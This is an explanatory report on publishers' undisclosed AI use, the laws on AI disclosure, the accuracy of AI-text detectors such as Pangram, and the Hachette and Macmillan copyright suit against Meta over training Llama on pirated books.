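The best argument for telling authors about AI use is that they suffer the consequences. Readers gave Paolini's novel one-star reviews because of a picture Tor had chosen, and Stephanie Johnson temporarily lost her chance at a prize because of a cover she would have refused. An author who doesn't know how the publisher made a cover may also tell readers, in good faith, that no AI was used on the book.

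Telling authors that a chatbot drafted the copy would also improve it, because they would be more likely to check every quotation. The notice could be one line in the email that already accompanies the cover or copy. Publishers can hardly call disclosure impractical when they expect it from authors.

The best argument against requiring disclosure is that publishers have never told authors which tools they use. They don't tell authors which freelancer wrote the flap copy or what software adjusted the colours. AI is now part of ordinary word processors and design programs, so a publisher that reported every use would send notices about spelling corrections and search keywords, and authors would soon stop reading them. Many authors would also object to harmless uses, and a small publicity team might spend more time defending a draft than it saved by using a chatbot. On this view, the author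 has lost nothing if the copy is accurate and well written.

That argument is convincing for keywords, target lists and grammar checks. It is weaker for text and pictures that the public will see, because many authors care how these are made, and few see the pitches and advertisements in time to judge their quality. Telling authors when AI has produced a cover picture or a substantial part of the published copy would meet most of the concerns on both sides. Uploading a manuscript to an AI tool should require the author's permission as well as notice, because the text belongs to the author.

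### Legal duties to disclose AI

None of the three recent laws relevant to AI in advertising requires a publisher to tell an author anything. They protect consumers and the public, and cover only a small part of what WIRED reported.

The US Federal Trade Commission's rule on fake reviews and testimonials took effect on 21 October 2024. It prohibits businesses from creating testimonials, including AI-written ones, that misrepresent whether the person giving the testimonial exists, whether they have used the product or what they thought of it. Each knowing violation can carry a penalty of up to $53,088, at the 2025 rate.

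For books, the rule applies to endorsements. A publisher would break it by printing chatbot-written praise under the name of a novelist who had never read the book. If the novelist had read the book and agreed with every word of the praise, using a chatbot to write it would probably not be a violation. The rule doesn't cover back-cover copy, which is the publisher's own description, or an invented quotation from the novel, which isn't anyone's opinion of the book. The general US ban on deceptive advertising might cover the quotation if it misled buyers, but the Commission would have to bring the case, because authors cannot sue under that law.

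Since 9 June 2026, New York's law on synthetic performers has required advertisers to clearly disclose any AI-made figure that gives the impression of a human performer but isn't recognisable as a real person. Advertisers are liable only if they actually know that an advertisement contains such a figure, and the penalty is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for later ones. A video advertisement in which an AI-made actress plays the heroine of a novel would probably need a notice, but an AI-made image of a lighthouse or a press release written by a chatbot would not. The law exempts audio advertisements and some advertisements for films, games and similar works in which the same AI-made performer appears. A publisher probably couldn't use the second exemption for a novel, because a novel has no performers.

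Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026, and it can cover an American publisher whose AI output is used in the EU. It requires companies to disclose "deepfakes", meaning AI-made pictures, sound or video that resemble real people, places or events and could pass for authentic. A realistic AI picture of a real city on a book cover might qualify, but a painted dragon would not. For obviously artistic or fictional works, the notice can be discreet enough not to spoil the work.

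The Article 50 rule on text is narrower still. It applies to AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest, and it exempts text that a person has reviewed and for which someone takes editorial responsibility. Back-cover copy for a novel would rarely inform the public on such matters. A press release for a book about an election might, but it would need no notice if a publicist checked it properly on the publisher's behalf. AI companies must also put machine-readable marks in their systems' output, and EU negotiators agreed in May 2026 to give them a few extra months to comply for existing systems.

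Amazon has a more direct rule for people who publish their own books through Kindle Direct Publishing. Since late 2023 they have had to tell Amazon if a book contains AI-generated text, images or translations, even if they edited the material afterwards. They don't have to report AI assistance such as brainstorming or grammar checks. Foster points out that the disclosure goes to Amazon and not necessarily to readers. Under this rule, a self-published novelist would have to declare an AI-made lighthouse on the cover, but a large publisher selling a book with the same picture through its ordinary Amazon account would not.

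## Whether AI use can be detected and how people react when told

Publishers have no legal duty to tell authors when they use AI, so an author who suspects that a chatbot wrote the back-cover copy may try an AI detector, software that estimates whether AI made a text or image. The best text detectors now make very few mistakes on unedited passages of several hundred words. Back-cover copy is shorter, and several people have usually worked on it, so a detector's result is harder to trust.

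### How a text detector works

The AI detector Pangram comes up in WIRED's report and in several recent disputes over fiction. It is a neural network trained on examples of human and AI writing to tell the two apart in new texts. Two of its developers, Emi and Spero (2024), call their method "hard negative mining with synthetic mirrors". A synthetic mirror is an AI-written counterpart to a human text, such as a second review of the same toaster at about the same length. Because the subject and length match, the network has to learn differences in the wording. The developers then run it on large collections of human writing, add the passages it wrongly labels as AI to the training data, and train it again.

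The finished network classifies a text without giving reasons, so a writer whose work it flags has no stated evidence to rebut. Max Spero, the company's chief executive, has acknowledged that the network's reasoning is largely uninterpretable, according to The Blaze's *Can you trust a machine to decide if a human wrote this?* (2026).

Some other detectors measure how predictable each word is to a language model, because AI-written text tends to use likely words. GPTZero, a rival commercial product, works partly this way.

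Pangram divides a long text into sections and labels each one. In the May 2026 version, a score of up to 0.25 means human and 0.75 or more means AI, with light and moderate AI assistance in between (Masrour, Spero and colleagues, 2026, *Pangram 3.3*). The percentage at the top of a report is the share of the text that Pangram classifies as AI-written, so a press release is marked "30% AI" when about a third of its text looks machine-written. Many people mistake this figure for the probability that AI was involved, as the essayist deBoer complains in *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken*.

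### Accuracy on longer text

In June 2026 the research group Epoch AI tested three commercial AI-text detectors on 495 passages of about 500 words, by 99 authors, all written before ChatGPT was released. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of them as AI-written. Originality.ai flagged 19, including 16 of the 165 passages of fiction. No detector missed more than 2 of the 297 passages that chatbots wrote from a short, simple prompt.

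A larger test in November had a similar result. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) ran Pangram 4.1 on 9,687 English texts that they were confident people had written, and it flagged none. It caught about 97 per cent of the texts written entirely by AI. One of the researchers works at Pangram, but *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) reports a similarly low false-positive rate for Pangram 4, which flagged 2 of 20,100 web pages from a control period.

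An author may not need a specialised detector. When Desai and colleagues asked ordinary chatbots who had written each text, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon matched Pangram's 97 per cent and wrongly flagged one human text. But the choice of chatbot matters, as DeepSeek V4.1 Flash got about one human text in seven wrong in a smaller sample.

Detectors can also disagree, so a text that passes one may be flagged by another. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) compared Pangram and GPTZero on 1,000 articles and found that they disagreed on 118. In 108 of those, Pangram classified the article as AI-generated and GPTZero classified it as human-written.

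### Short, edited and formulaic text

Short texts give a detector less evidence, because each word adds only a little. *Why does Pangram have a minimum word count?* (Masrour, 2025) gives the example of "delve", which was nearly 15 times as common in Pangram's AI texts as in its human ones, though anyone might write it once. Pangram required at least 50 words at that time and 75 by January 2026, according to *Pangram 3.1* (Emi, Thai and colleagues, 2026). Back-cover copy of 200 words meets that minimum, but an advertising headline is too short.

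Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, work out how length affects detectors that average a score over all the words in a text. An average of few words varies more, so more human texts end up above the threshold by chance. If a detector wrongly flags 1 per cent of human texts at a length of n₀ words, and human texts have the same average score at every length, its false-alarm rate at a length of n words is:

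1 − Φ(2.33 × √(n/n₀))

Φ is the share of a normal bell curve below a given point. The rate rises to 5 per cent at half the original length and to 12 per cent at a quarter.

Setting a separate threshold for each text length keeps the false alarm rate steady, but the detector then misses more AI text. Janga and Zhan tried this with a free detector, Binoculars, allowing a false alarm rate of 5 per cent. Binoculars caught 59 per cent of AI texts at 200 tokens (about 150 words) and 22 per cent at 50 tokens.

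Other free detectors fail in different ways on short text. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) reports that RADAR flagged 61 per cent of 50-word human texts as AI. Fast-DetectGPT kept false alarms at 1 per cent but caught only 32 per cent of AI texts at that length.

Commercial detectors do much better. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) tested detectors on 1,992 human passages from before 2020 and on AI versions by four models. On restaurant reviews of about 130 words, Pangram wrongly flagged 0.75 per cent of the human reviews and missed at most 2 per cent of each model's. GPTZero wrongly flagged 1 per cent and missed between 2 and 7 per cent.

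Editing is probably a bigger obstacle than length to detecting AI use in back-cover copy. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) tested abstracts of academic papers, which are about as long as back-cover copy. The detector Pangram flagged none of the 306 originals from 2013 to 2015, but it flagged 64 per cent of the same abstracts after a chatbot had reworked their wording. It caught fewer than 4 per cent of AI-made versions that had been put through a "humanizer", a tool for disguising AI text.

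Company blog posts are the closest material in these tests to publishers' copy. According to *SlopShape* (2026), a detector that looks at wording can identify unedited AI posts almost perfectly, but is unreliable once someone has reworded them. So a detector might flag 200 words that a copywriter wrote and asked Claude to tighten, but miss a Claude draft after the copywriter had rewritten most of its sentences.

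AI copy can also be harder to detect when a publisher's prompt includes earlier jackets as examples of style. When Epoch AI gave chatbots five passages by an author to imitate, Pangram missed 10 per cent of the results. It missed 1 per cent of the fiction and 25 per cent of the scientific writing. Copy from a newly released model may also escape detection. Pangram (2026) acknowledged in May that its detector had been classifying some text from the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models as human, and retrained it to fix this.

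Back-cover copy is formulaic. The copy for a thriller often introduces a heroine, reveals that she has a secret and ends by asking whom she can trust. Masrour and colleagues warn that templated writing, lists and instructions are more likely to be wrongly flagged as AI-generated. Pangram's *All About False Positives in AI Detectors* puts the company's false-alarm rate at 0.003 per cent for books and 0.23 per cent for recipes. Both rates are low, but the company gives no figure for back-cover copy.

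Running the text of 1,000 book jackets from before 2020 through the detector would show how often it mistakes human writing for AI. The Decoder's *Pangram says its new AI text detector makes only one mistake* (2026) reports that Pangram charges 5 cents per 100 words, so the test would cost about $100. Testing chatbot versions of the same jackets, with and without an editor's changes, would show how much AI copy the detector misses.

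### How often a flag is right

The reliability of a flag also depends on what share of the texts are AI-made. Suppose a detector catches 95 per cent of AI texts and wrongly flags 1 per cent of human ones, and an agent runs it on 1,000 pieces of back-cover copy. If chatbots wrote 200 of them, the detector flags 190 of those and 8 of the 800 human ones, so 96 per cent of its flags are right. If chatbots wrote only 20, it flags 19 of those and about 10 of the 980 human ones, so 66 per cent of its flags are right.

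The table repeats the calculation with rates measured on short text. The Pangram and GPTZero rates are averages over the four AI models and come from Jabarian and Imas. The Binoculars rates come from Janga and Zhan.

| Detector and text | AI texts caught | Human texts flagged | Flags that are right if 20% are AI | Flags that are right if 2% are AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 95% | 1% | 96% | 66% |
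| Pangram, restaurant reviews of about 130 words | 99% | 0.75% | 97% | 73% |
| GPTZero, the same reviews | 96% | 1% | 96% | 66% |
| Pangram, restaurant reviews under 50 words | 97.5% | 2.5% | 91% | 44% |
| Binoculars, about 150 words | 59% | 5% | 75% | 19% |

The Pangram rows probably overstate the rate of false alarms. Jabarian and Imas chose the threshold that best separated the human and AI texts in each genre, and for restaurant reviews it was only 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. With the threshold at 0.5, Pangram flagged none of the 1,992 human passages and missed 1 to 3 per cent of the AI ones. The sample also had only 100 different human restaurant reviews, so the true rates could be noticeably higher or lower.

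Pangram did better on longer texts. It raised no false alarms in 9,687 of them, so its true false-alarm rate for similar texts is unlikely to be above 3 in 10,000. At that rate, about 98 per cent of Pangram's flags would be right even if only 2 per cent of the texts were AI-made.

Nobody has published the share of back-cover copy that chatbots write at the three publishers, but given what their employees told WIRED, it is probably well above 2 per cent. A Pangram flag on 200 words of their copy would therefore be fairly good evidence that someone had used AI on it, though not that AI had written the first draft. A clean result would be much weaker evidence that nobody had used AI, because editing can hide it.

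### *Daggermouth* and false accusations

On 27 July 2026 The Atlantic reported that *Daggermouth*, a bestselling dystopian romance by H.M. Wolfe, had hallmarks of AI use. Wolfe had self-published the book before Simon & Schuster acquired the rights. She denies the allegation and says generative AI has no place in the writing process. Simon & Schuster said nobody should draw conclusions about an author's work from AI detectors "that have been shown to produce false positives", according to Hindustan Times.

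The Atlantic relied on *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026), for which Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues ran the full text of 14,419 self-published genre novels through Pangram. They found that in 20 per cent of the books, more than a quarter of the text showed AI use.

Chance errors are unlikely to explain a high score on a whole novel. A 90,000-word book might be divided into about 300 windows of text, and a detector that wrongly flagged one window in a thousand would most likely flag none of them. But the errors may not be independent. Because one author wrote the whole book, a detector that mistakes that author's style for AI writing could do so throughout.

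The scores also call for caution because the researchers counted every window that Pangram did not label "Human Written", including those it classed as only lightly AI-assisted. A novelist who wrote every scene and then had a chatbot polish the sentences could get a high score, as could one whose freelance editor had used a chatbot without mentioning it. The score is evidence of AI use somewhere in the process, but it does not establish that AI wrote *Daggermouth* or that Wolfe's denial is dishonest.

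Many readers defended Wolfe. A TikTok reviewer quoted by ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), a blog about AI and copyright, pointed out that the author had admitted nothing and the publisher had not acted. Warner, a publisher, noted in *Book Publishing Doesn't Know What It Thinks About AI* that many people were calling the article a hit piece, and blamed part of the confusion on the industry's lack of an agreed AI policy.

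Other writers say detectors have wrongly flagged their work. Pangram labelled a 300-word section of one of deBoer's essays entirely AI-written, with high confidence, but labelled the whole essay of about 5,000 words entirely human. It also labelled the flagged section human when it was split into smaller pieces. According to Niumata in *The $2.5 Million Question*, Kathleen Schmidt, who writes a newsletter on publishing, got a result of 80 per cent AI for writing she says is all her own.

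Spero offered a bounty for human writing that Pangram wrongly flags. InsideHook's *A Case Against Pangram, the AI Detection Software That Works* reports that by December 2026 people had found only one example, a poem of more than 24,000 words by Tao Lin that repeats "the next night we ate whale" over 4,000 times. That count excludes deBoer's and Schmidt's results, perhaps because they came from an earlier version of Pangram or because outsiders cannot confirm how the two wrote their texts.

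Even a rare error can seriously harm the person accused, and suspicion can change how people write. The Week's *Pangram* reports that the journalist Alex Kirshner checks every draft with Pangram and has rewritten his own sentences to pass its check. InsideHook reports a backlash against using detectors to discredit writers of colour who win prizes. Spero himself says the detector should "never be the ending arbiter".

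### The rejection letters

The agents compared several rejection emails from the same editors, which is better evidence than one odd email because a phrase that looks natural once can look mechanical when it is repeated across emails.

*People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025) found that frequent users identify AI text accurately, from signs such as flawless grammar, a formal and consistently positive tone, and tidy, optimistic endings. But editors' polite rejection letters often have all of these signs, and did long before chatbots. An editor might praise the prose, regret not falling in love with the book and wish the agent luck in finding it the right home.

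Several similar emails are also weaker evidence than they seem, because an editor's formal style or a saved template can make them all look suspicious for the same reason. Suppose an agent wrongly suspects 1 human-written email in 100. The chance of wrongly suspecting three in a row would be one in a million only if the mistakes were independent.

The agents could learn more from a comparison with letters the same editors wrote before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. If an editor's emails were short and blunt until 2025 and then became long and balanced, a long-standing habit could not explain the change, though a new template or a new assistant still could.

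Without that comparison, the letters make it plausible that some editors use AI for rejections, especially since employees at all three companies thought so too. The letters don't show whether an editor read the manuscript, or whether a chatbot invented the reasons for rejecting it or only reworded the editor's notes politely. They also aren't evidence about back-cover copy, which a different department may well have written.

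### Greeley's memo

The AI detector Pangram flagged part of Greeley's memo to Simon & Schuster staff. Infobae does not give the score, the length of the flagged part or the version of Pangram.

A detector's finding that part of a text is AI-written is less reliable than a finding that the whole text is. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested detectors on essays from before ChatGPT. Pangram gave very few false alarms when only "AI" results were counted, but many more when "mixed" results were included. A longer text also has more windows that could be wrongly flagged. If a memo had ten windows and each had a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one would be almost 10 per cent. At the error rates Pangram claims, it would be far smaller.

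An official memo is also fairly formulaic, and the company's lawyers or communications staff may have contributed to it. But Simon & Schuster gives its employees AI tools, so it would not be surprising if someone had used one here. The flag makes it more likely than not that AI drafted or reworked some of the memo. It does not show that Greeley used AI himself, and an internal memo is poor evidence of how the company writes publicity.

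Simon & Schuster's objection to judging Wolfe by a detector applies to Greeley too, if anything more strongly, because a memo has much less text to analyze than a novel.

### Labels and detectors for pictures

Provenance labels are an alternative to guessing from a picture whether AI made it. Content Credentials, an industry standard, attach a signed record to an image file that lists the tools used to make and edit it. A screenshot loses the record, many websites remove it, and a printed jacket cannot carry it. Google's SynthID hides a faint pattern in the pixels of pictures from Google's image generators. The pattern can survive cropping and compression, but heavy editing may destroy it, and a Midjourney picture would not normally contain it. With either system, a picture without a label may still be AI-generated.

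Image detectors look for traces that generators leave. Pangram added image scanning to its plans in July 2026, but eesel AI's *Pangram 4* says the company calls this a research preview. Book covers are difficult for any detector because designers add lettering, change colours and paint over parts of the picture. If a designer has used AI only to extend the sky, most of the cover is still a photograph.

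Finding the original picture in a stock library, as people did with *Fractal Noise*, is better evidence than a detector's score. A reverse image search is free and can lead to a page where the contributor has declared AI use, but it won't help with a picture that a publisher's own designer generated.

### How people react when told

In 13 experiments with more than 5,000 people, Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona found that people who disclose using AI are trusted less than those who don't. According to the abstract of their 2025 paper, *The transparency dilemma*, this held for professors, analysts, creative workers and investment funds, whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. Schilke and Reimann attribute the loss of trust to a feeling that using AI for the work is not quite legitimate.

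The University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* reports that trust fell even when the notice said that AI had only proofread the text or that a person had reviewed the output. A publisher's use of a phrase such as "AI-assisted, human-approved" may therefore not reassure authors.

Trust fell furthest when someone other than the person who used AI revealed it, for example after running a detector. Schilke called this "the worst possible outcome". Paolini's readers found out about the AI use in his cover in much the same way.

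The effect on fiction seems to be smaller. In *Know Your Author* (2026), people read the same short stories with an AI label, a human label or no label. The AI label did not reliably change their ratings. It made people who disliked AI less willing to recommend the stories, but had little or no such effect on those who liked AI. Readers also thought stories with the AI label had taken less time to write, and this belief was associated with enjoying them less. But 14 per cent of participants could not remember the label they had just seen, and the study was too small to rule out a modest negative effect.

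*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) also had mixed results. Labels made people consider the content less accurate but had limited effects beyond that. This might matter more for a cookbook or a history, where buyers need to trust the facts, than for a thriller.

These findings are compatible because Schilke and Reimann measured trust in the person or organisation that used AI, while the fiction experiment measured opinions of a story. A reader could enjoy a book just as much after learning that a chatbot wrote its back-cover copy and still think less of the publisher for not disclosing it.

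In Chakrabarty and colleagues' sample, books with substantial AI text made up 20 per cent of titles but only 12 per cent of sales. None of those books disclosed whether it contained AI text, so the gap cannot measure how buyers respond to a disclosure. A shop-page test like the one for comparing human and chatbot copy could measure that by showing some visitors a line such as "AI helped write this description".

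### Why a publisher might stay silent

If disclosing AI use reduces trust and being exposed reduces it further, whether a publisher loses less by disclosing or by staying silent depends on how likely exposure is. Suppose a publisher would lose 10 units of goodwill by disclosing and 30 by being exposed. Staying silent would then lose less goodwill on average as long as the chance of exposure is below one in three. For an edited paragraph of back-cover copy, the chance is probably far lower, because a detector may miss the AI use and a flag would not prove it. Hiding AI use in a cover picture is riskier, since thousands of people will look at the picture and one of them may find it in a stock library.

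Exposure of undisclosed AI use may also harm the author, as Paolini's one-star reviews showed. An author with more to lose than the publisher would want disclosure in cases where the publisher would prefer silence.

This reasoning explains silence towards readers better than silence towards authors. A publisher could tell an author privately before publication and avoid any public reaction, though the author might still object.

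Better detection would weaken the incentive to hide AI use. In an essay for The Conversation (2025), Schilke and Reimann suggest that the threat of exposure can persuade people to follow a disclosure rule if an organisation enforces it strictly, for instance with detectors. They also suggest making AI use accepted at work, which might reduce the penalty for admitting it. Gaining that acceptance would be hard in publishing while so many authors object to AI on principle.

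Authors also often don't disclose their AI use. In a survey of more than 1,200 authors by BookBub, a book-promotion service, 74 per cent of those who used generative AI said they did not tell readers, according to Her Campus. Those who told readers mostly did so through newsletters, social media, websites or blogs. The survey results don't include the others' reasons for not telling readers. Some may have feared a backlash, while others may have used AI only for research or advertisements and thought there was nothing to disclose.

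Less is known about publishing staff. The Book Industry Study Group found that nearly half of book-industry professionals used AI at work, but that figure doesn't show how many of them told an author. A useful survey would ask publicists and designers whether they had used AI on a particular book's copy or cover in the past year, whether the author knew, and who was responsible for telling the author.

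## The copyright suit against Meta and the charge of hypocrisy

Some of the anger at publishers in October 2026 came from the belief that they were suing AI companies while using AI themselves. Of the three publishers, only Hachette is fighting Meta in court, although a common summary of WIRED's first report wrongly includes HarperCollins and Simon & Schuster.

### Who is suing Meta

Hachette sued Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, on 5 May 2026. The other plaintiffs are Elsevier, Cengage, Macmillan, McGraw Hill, the novelist Scott Turow and the company that owns Turow's copyrights (*Class Action Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial*, 2026, p. 1). Hachette and Macmillan are the only Big Five publishers among the plaintiffs, since Elsevier publishes scientific journals, and Cengage and McGraw Hill publish textbooks.

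*Judge Chhabria rules the publishers' transferred suit against Meta is related to Kadrey* (2026), from PayAuthors, a site that tracks AI copyright cases, listed the same plaintiffs on 22 October, and HarperCollins and Simon & Schuster were still not among them. Neither appears to have sued any other AI developer. Dow Jones and the New York Post, which belong to News Corp, as HarperCollins does, brought a similar suit against the AI search company Perplexity in 2024.

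Both publishers, the rest of the Big Five and eight other publishers have sued the pirate site Anna's Archive, according to the Association of American Publishers. On 19 May 2026 a judge issued a default judgment ordering the site to stop copying and distributing the publishers' files, according to the copyright blogger Currier (2026), citing Publishers Weekly. Anna's Archive does not develop AI, but Meta allegedly got some of its books there, which may be why people confuse the two cases.

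HarperCollins and Simon & Schuster did not sue Meta, but they could share in any damages if the court approves the class the plaintiffs have proposed. It would include everyone who owns a registered copyright in a book or journal article that Meta copied without permission. That includes "beneficial" owners, who are normally authors who have signed over their rights in return for royalties. The work must have been registered within three months of publication, or within five years of publication and before Meta copied it.

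### What the publishers allege

Meta's large language model is called Llama. According to the complaint, two collections of text copied from websites made up 82 per cent of the training material for the first version, released in 2023. One of them included books from Z-Library, a pirate site that the US government has repeatedly tried to shut down.

Meta also wanted better text than most websites offer, and one employee wrote that the best resources "are definitely books". The publishers say Meta downloaded more than two million publications in 2022 from LibGen, another pirate site. In early 2023 Meta discussed raising its budget for licensing data from $17 million to $200 million, but in April it stopped pursuing licences and went back to LibGen. One employee explained that if Meta licensed a single book, it could not "lean into the fair use strategy".

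Meta got many of these files by torrenting, in which users download pieces of a file from one another and usually upload pieces to others at the same time. The publishers say Meta's logs for April to July 2024 record 134.6 terabytes of downloads and 40.42 terabytes of uploads. Because of the uploads, the plaintiffs can accuse Meta of distributing books as well as copying them.

They put the total at more than 267 terabytes, or "hundreds of millions of publications". But elsewhere in the complaint they estimate that 40 terabytes is about 5 million long books, and at that rate 267 terabytes would be about 33 million. Hundreds of millions could be right only if most of the files were much shorter, as journal articles are.

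The publishers also accuse Meta of removing copyright notices, authors' names and publication details to hide where its material came from. They say it used scripts to delete this information from the LibGen books but left it in books from Project Gutenberg, a free library of out-of-copyright works. That difference is suspicious, but a Meta manager wrote that the company sometimes removed copyright text during routine cleaning because it was so repetitive. A court could accept that explanation for at least some of the deletions.

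The plaintiffs say Zuckerberg personally authorised the copying. Their evidence includes a message in which an employee wrote that Meta decided to torrent books only after "a prior escalation to MZ". They also say Meta's business team received verbal instructions to stop seeking licences after the question was referred to him. This is good evidence that the question reached Zuckerberg but weaker evidence of what he decided. Verbal instructions may have left no written record.

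Llama's answers are the least convincing evidence in the complaint. When someone asked it about Turow's novel *Presumed Innocent*, its answer was that it had been trained on a digital version of the book. A language model can easily generate a false account of its training. Meta's internal messages and download logs are much better evidence.

### Meta's fair use defence and the Kadrey ruling

Meta said it would fight the suit "aggressively" and that courts had rightly found that training AI on copyrighted material can be fair use, according to a Reuters report carried by CNA. To decide whether copying is fair use, US judges consider its purpose, the nature of the original work, how much of that work the defendant copied, and the effect on the work's market.

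One ruling in Meta's favour came in *Kadrey v. Meta*, a suit by thirteen authors, including Sarah Silverman and Ta-Nehisi Coates, over the training of Llama. In June 2025 Judge Vince Chhabria of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Meta on most of the case in his *Order Denying the Plaintiffs' Motion for Partial Summary Judgment*. He found that the training was "highly transformative", meaning that it used the books for a purpose very different from reading, and that the plaintiffs had not produced adequate evidence of harm.

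The ruling covers only those thirteen authors. Chhabria wrote that it did not establish that Meta's training was lawful, according to Publishers Weekly's *Meta Wins AI Copyright Case but Judge Writes Roadmap for Authors Revenge*. He thought the authors might well have won with evidence of "market dilution", according to the law firm Goodwin's *Northern District of California Judge Rules That Meta's Training of AI Models* (2025). On this theory, a model trained on romance novels could harm their authors without copying a sentence, because people would use it to produce thousands of competing romances and readers would buy fewer of the originals.

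The table compares the publishers' six claims with the outcome of the nearest claims in *Kadrey*.

| Publishers' claim | Defendant | Outcome in *Kadrey* |
|---|---|---|
| Copying books by torrenting | Meta and Zuckerberg | Fair use, because Meta copied them for training |
| Copying text scraped from websites | Meta and Zuckerberg | No ruling |
| Copying during training | Meta and Zuckerberg | Fair use on the authors' evidence |
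| Distributing books by torrenting | Meta and Zuckerberg | Not decided in 2025 |
| Contributing to Meta's infringement | Zuckerberg | The authors did not sue him |
| Removing copyright information | Meta | Failed, because the copying was fair use |

The publishers' last claim could fail in the same way. According to MLex, Chhabria reasoned that removing the information could not have furthered an infringement if there was none. So if the publishers lose on copying, they will probably lose on the copyright notices too.

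The publishers have tried to supply the evidence missing from *Kadrey*, and their lawyers quote Chhabria's warning that AI could produce millions of competing works. In one of their tests, Llama wrote a guide to Watkins Glen, a state park in New York, in the style of Becky Lomax, who writes for Hachette's Moon travel series. In another, it produced a ten-chapter sequel to Turow's *Innocent*. They also cite a 2026 study of hundreds of self-help books on Amazon, which found that AI had probably written roughly three-quarters of them.

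These examples are good evidence that Llama can produce competing books, but they don't show how many sales Hachette or Turow lost. The Turow sequel is also a poor substitute, because it turns Tommy Molto, the prosecutor in Turow's novels, into the hero's defence lawyer, which few Turow readers would accept. Chakrabarty and colleagues' finding that AI text was common in self-published novels is better evidence of a flood of AI books, but it doesn't show which of them people wrote with Llama rather than ChatGPT or Claude.

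An example from a textbook is stronger evidence of direct copying. The plaintiffs gave Llama two sentences from a Cengage calculus book, and it continued with four of the book's examples, nearly word for word. In *Kadrey*, nobody had got Llama to reproduce more than about 50 words from the authors' books. But students and teachers quote popular textbooks on many websites, so Llama may have memorised this one much more thoroughly than a typical novel.

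The publishers also say Meta deprived them of licence fees. Chhabria rejected that argument in *Kadrey*, according to The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026). In September 2026 an appeals court in Philadelphia accepted a similar argument in a case about an AI legal search tool. That court's decisions do not bind courts in California, and it distinguished the tool from AI systems that write new text.

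### From New York to California

The publishers sued in New York, where Hachette and Macmillan have their headquarters. Meta asked the court to move the case to California, where it already faced similar suits. Authors Alliance represents authors who want their work widely read. Its *Update Elsevier is suing Meta* (2026) describes the dispute over location as a minor battle for control. Filing in New York was convenient for the publishers and raised Meta's costs, while Meta wanted lower costs and more control.

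A second dispute was over who should represent authors. Kenneth Saladin, a retired biology professor, asked to represent textbook authors separately from the publishers, but the New York judge, P. Kevin Castel, refused, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Proposed intervenor Dr Kenneth Saladin loses bid to intervene* (2026). Saladin and other textbook authors then filed their own suit in California. In October the publishers opposed the authors' request for their own lead lawyers in that case, calling it premature and unnecessary, according to PayAuthors' *Publishers suing Meta oppose textbook authors' bid for their own interim class counsel* (2026).

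Authors and publishers have the same interest in proving that Meta copied a book, and separate lawyers would duplicate some of that work. But their interests may diverge when they divide the damages.

Castel's court transferred the publishers' case on 25 September, according to *Meta Generative AI Copyright Litigation*, a page by the publishers' lawyers, Keller Rohrback. On 14 October the publishers asked to have the case assigned to Chhabria, and Meta agreed that it was related to *Kadrey*. The publishers said that having a single judge would avoid duplicated work and conflicting results, according to PayAuthors' *Publishers ask that their transferred suit against Meta be assigned to Judge Chhabria* (2026). They may also have wanted Chhabria because he had already described the evidence that could beat Meta.

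Chhabria signed an order on 22 October declaring the cases related. The case number now on Keller Rohrback's page ends in Chhabria's initials, so the court has evidently assigned him the case. He has not set a trial date.

The first trial over Meta's alleged book piracy, brought by the business publisher Entrepreneur Media, is due to start on 3 May 2027. Chhabria told Meta's lead lawyer that the case "is going to trial" that day, according to PayAuthors' *Judge Chhabria moves the first Meta book-piracy trial up to May 3* (2026). The outcome won't bind Hachette or Macmillan, but the trial will let their lawyers see early on how Meta defends itself before a jury.

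Other rulings in the California cases may affect the publishers too. *Judge Says Mark Zuckerberg Must Sit For Deposition In AI Copyright Cases* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that in August a judge refused to excuse Zuckerberg from a deposition (sworn questioning before trial). His answers could fill the gap in the evidence about what he authorised. *Judge Removes Boies Schiller As Class Counsel In AI Case* (Weld, 2026) reports that in November a judge removed the law firm Boies Schiller Flexner, which does not represent the publishers, as interim lead counsel for a group of authors suing Meta.

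The *Kadrey* plaintiffs asked in June for permission to appeal immediately against the ruling that Meta's downloads from pirate sites were fair use. They cited conflicting decisions, according to MLex's *Authors seek to appeal US ruling that downloading from shadow libraries is fair use* (2026). Chhabria decided in July to wait until he could send the issue to the appeals court with other cases in a "tidy package", according to Law360's *Kadrey et al v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026). The publishers may therefore have to argue their case before any appeals court has reviewed his reasoning.

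### Other suits and a licence

Hachette also sued Google in New York on 10 July 2026, together with Cengage, Elsevier and Turow, according to *Hachette, Scott Turow Sue Google for Using Books to Train AI* (Katz, 2026). The plaintiffs accuse Google of building its Gemini models with books from Google Books, online libraries and allegedly pirated websites. Earlier in the year, Hachette and Cengage had tried to join an older suit against Google by illustrators and writers, according to another report relayed by Currier.

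HarperCollins took a different approach in 2024 by licensing some of its older non-fiction to Microsoft to train an AI model. The deal covered only books whose authors opted in. Regina Brooks, president of the Association of American Literary Agents, praised publishers that involved authors in this way, according to Publishers Weekly's *Book Biz to Big Tech Pay Up Then We Can Make Up* (2025). The reported fee was $5,000 a book for three years, split equally between the author and HarperCollins.

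The table sets each publisher's suits beside its reported business with AI companies.

| Publisher | AI developers it is suing | Reported business with AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| Hachette | Meta, Google | Supports AI tools for "operational purposes"; no reported purchase of a named product |
| Macmillan | Meta | Phased out its chatbot NOA; staff say it is trying to bring in Google's Gemini |
| HarperCollins | None known | Licensed books to Microsoft; staff say it bought Claude, ChatGPT and Jasper licences |
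| Simon & Schuster | None known | Has approved company-wide tools; staff describe a workshop with OpenAI |

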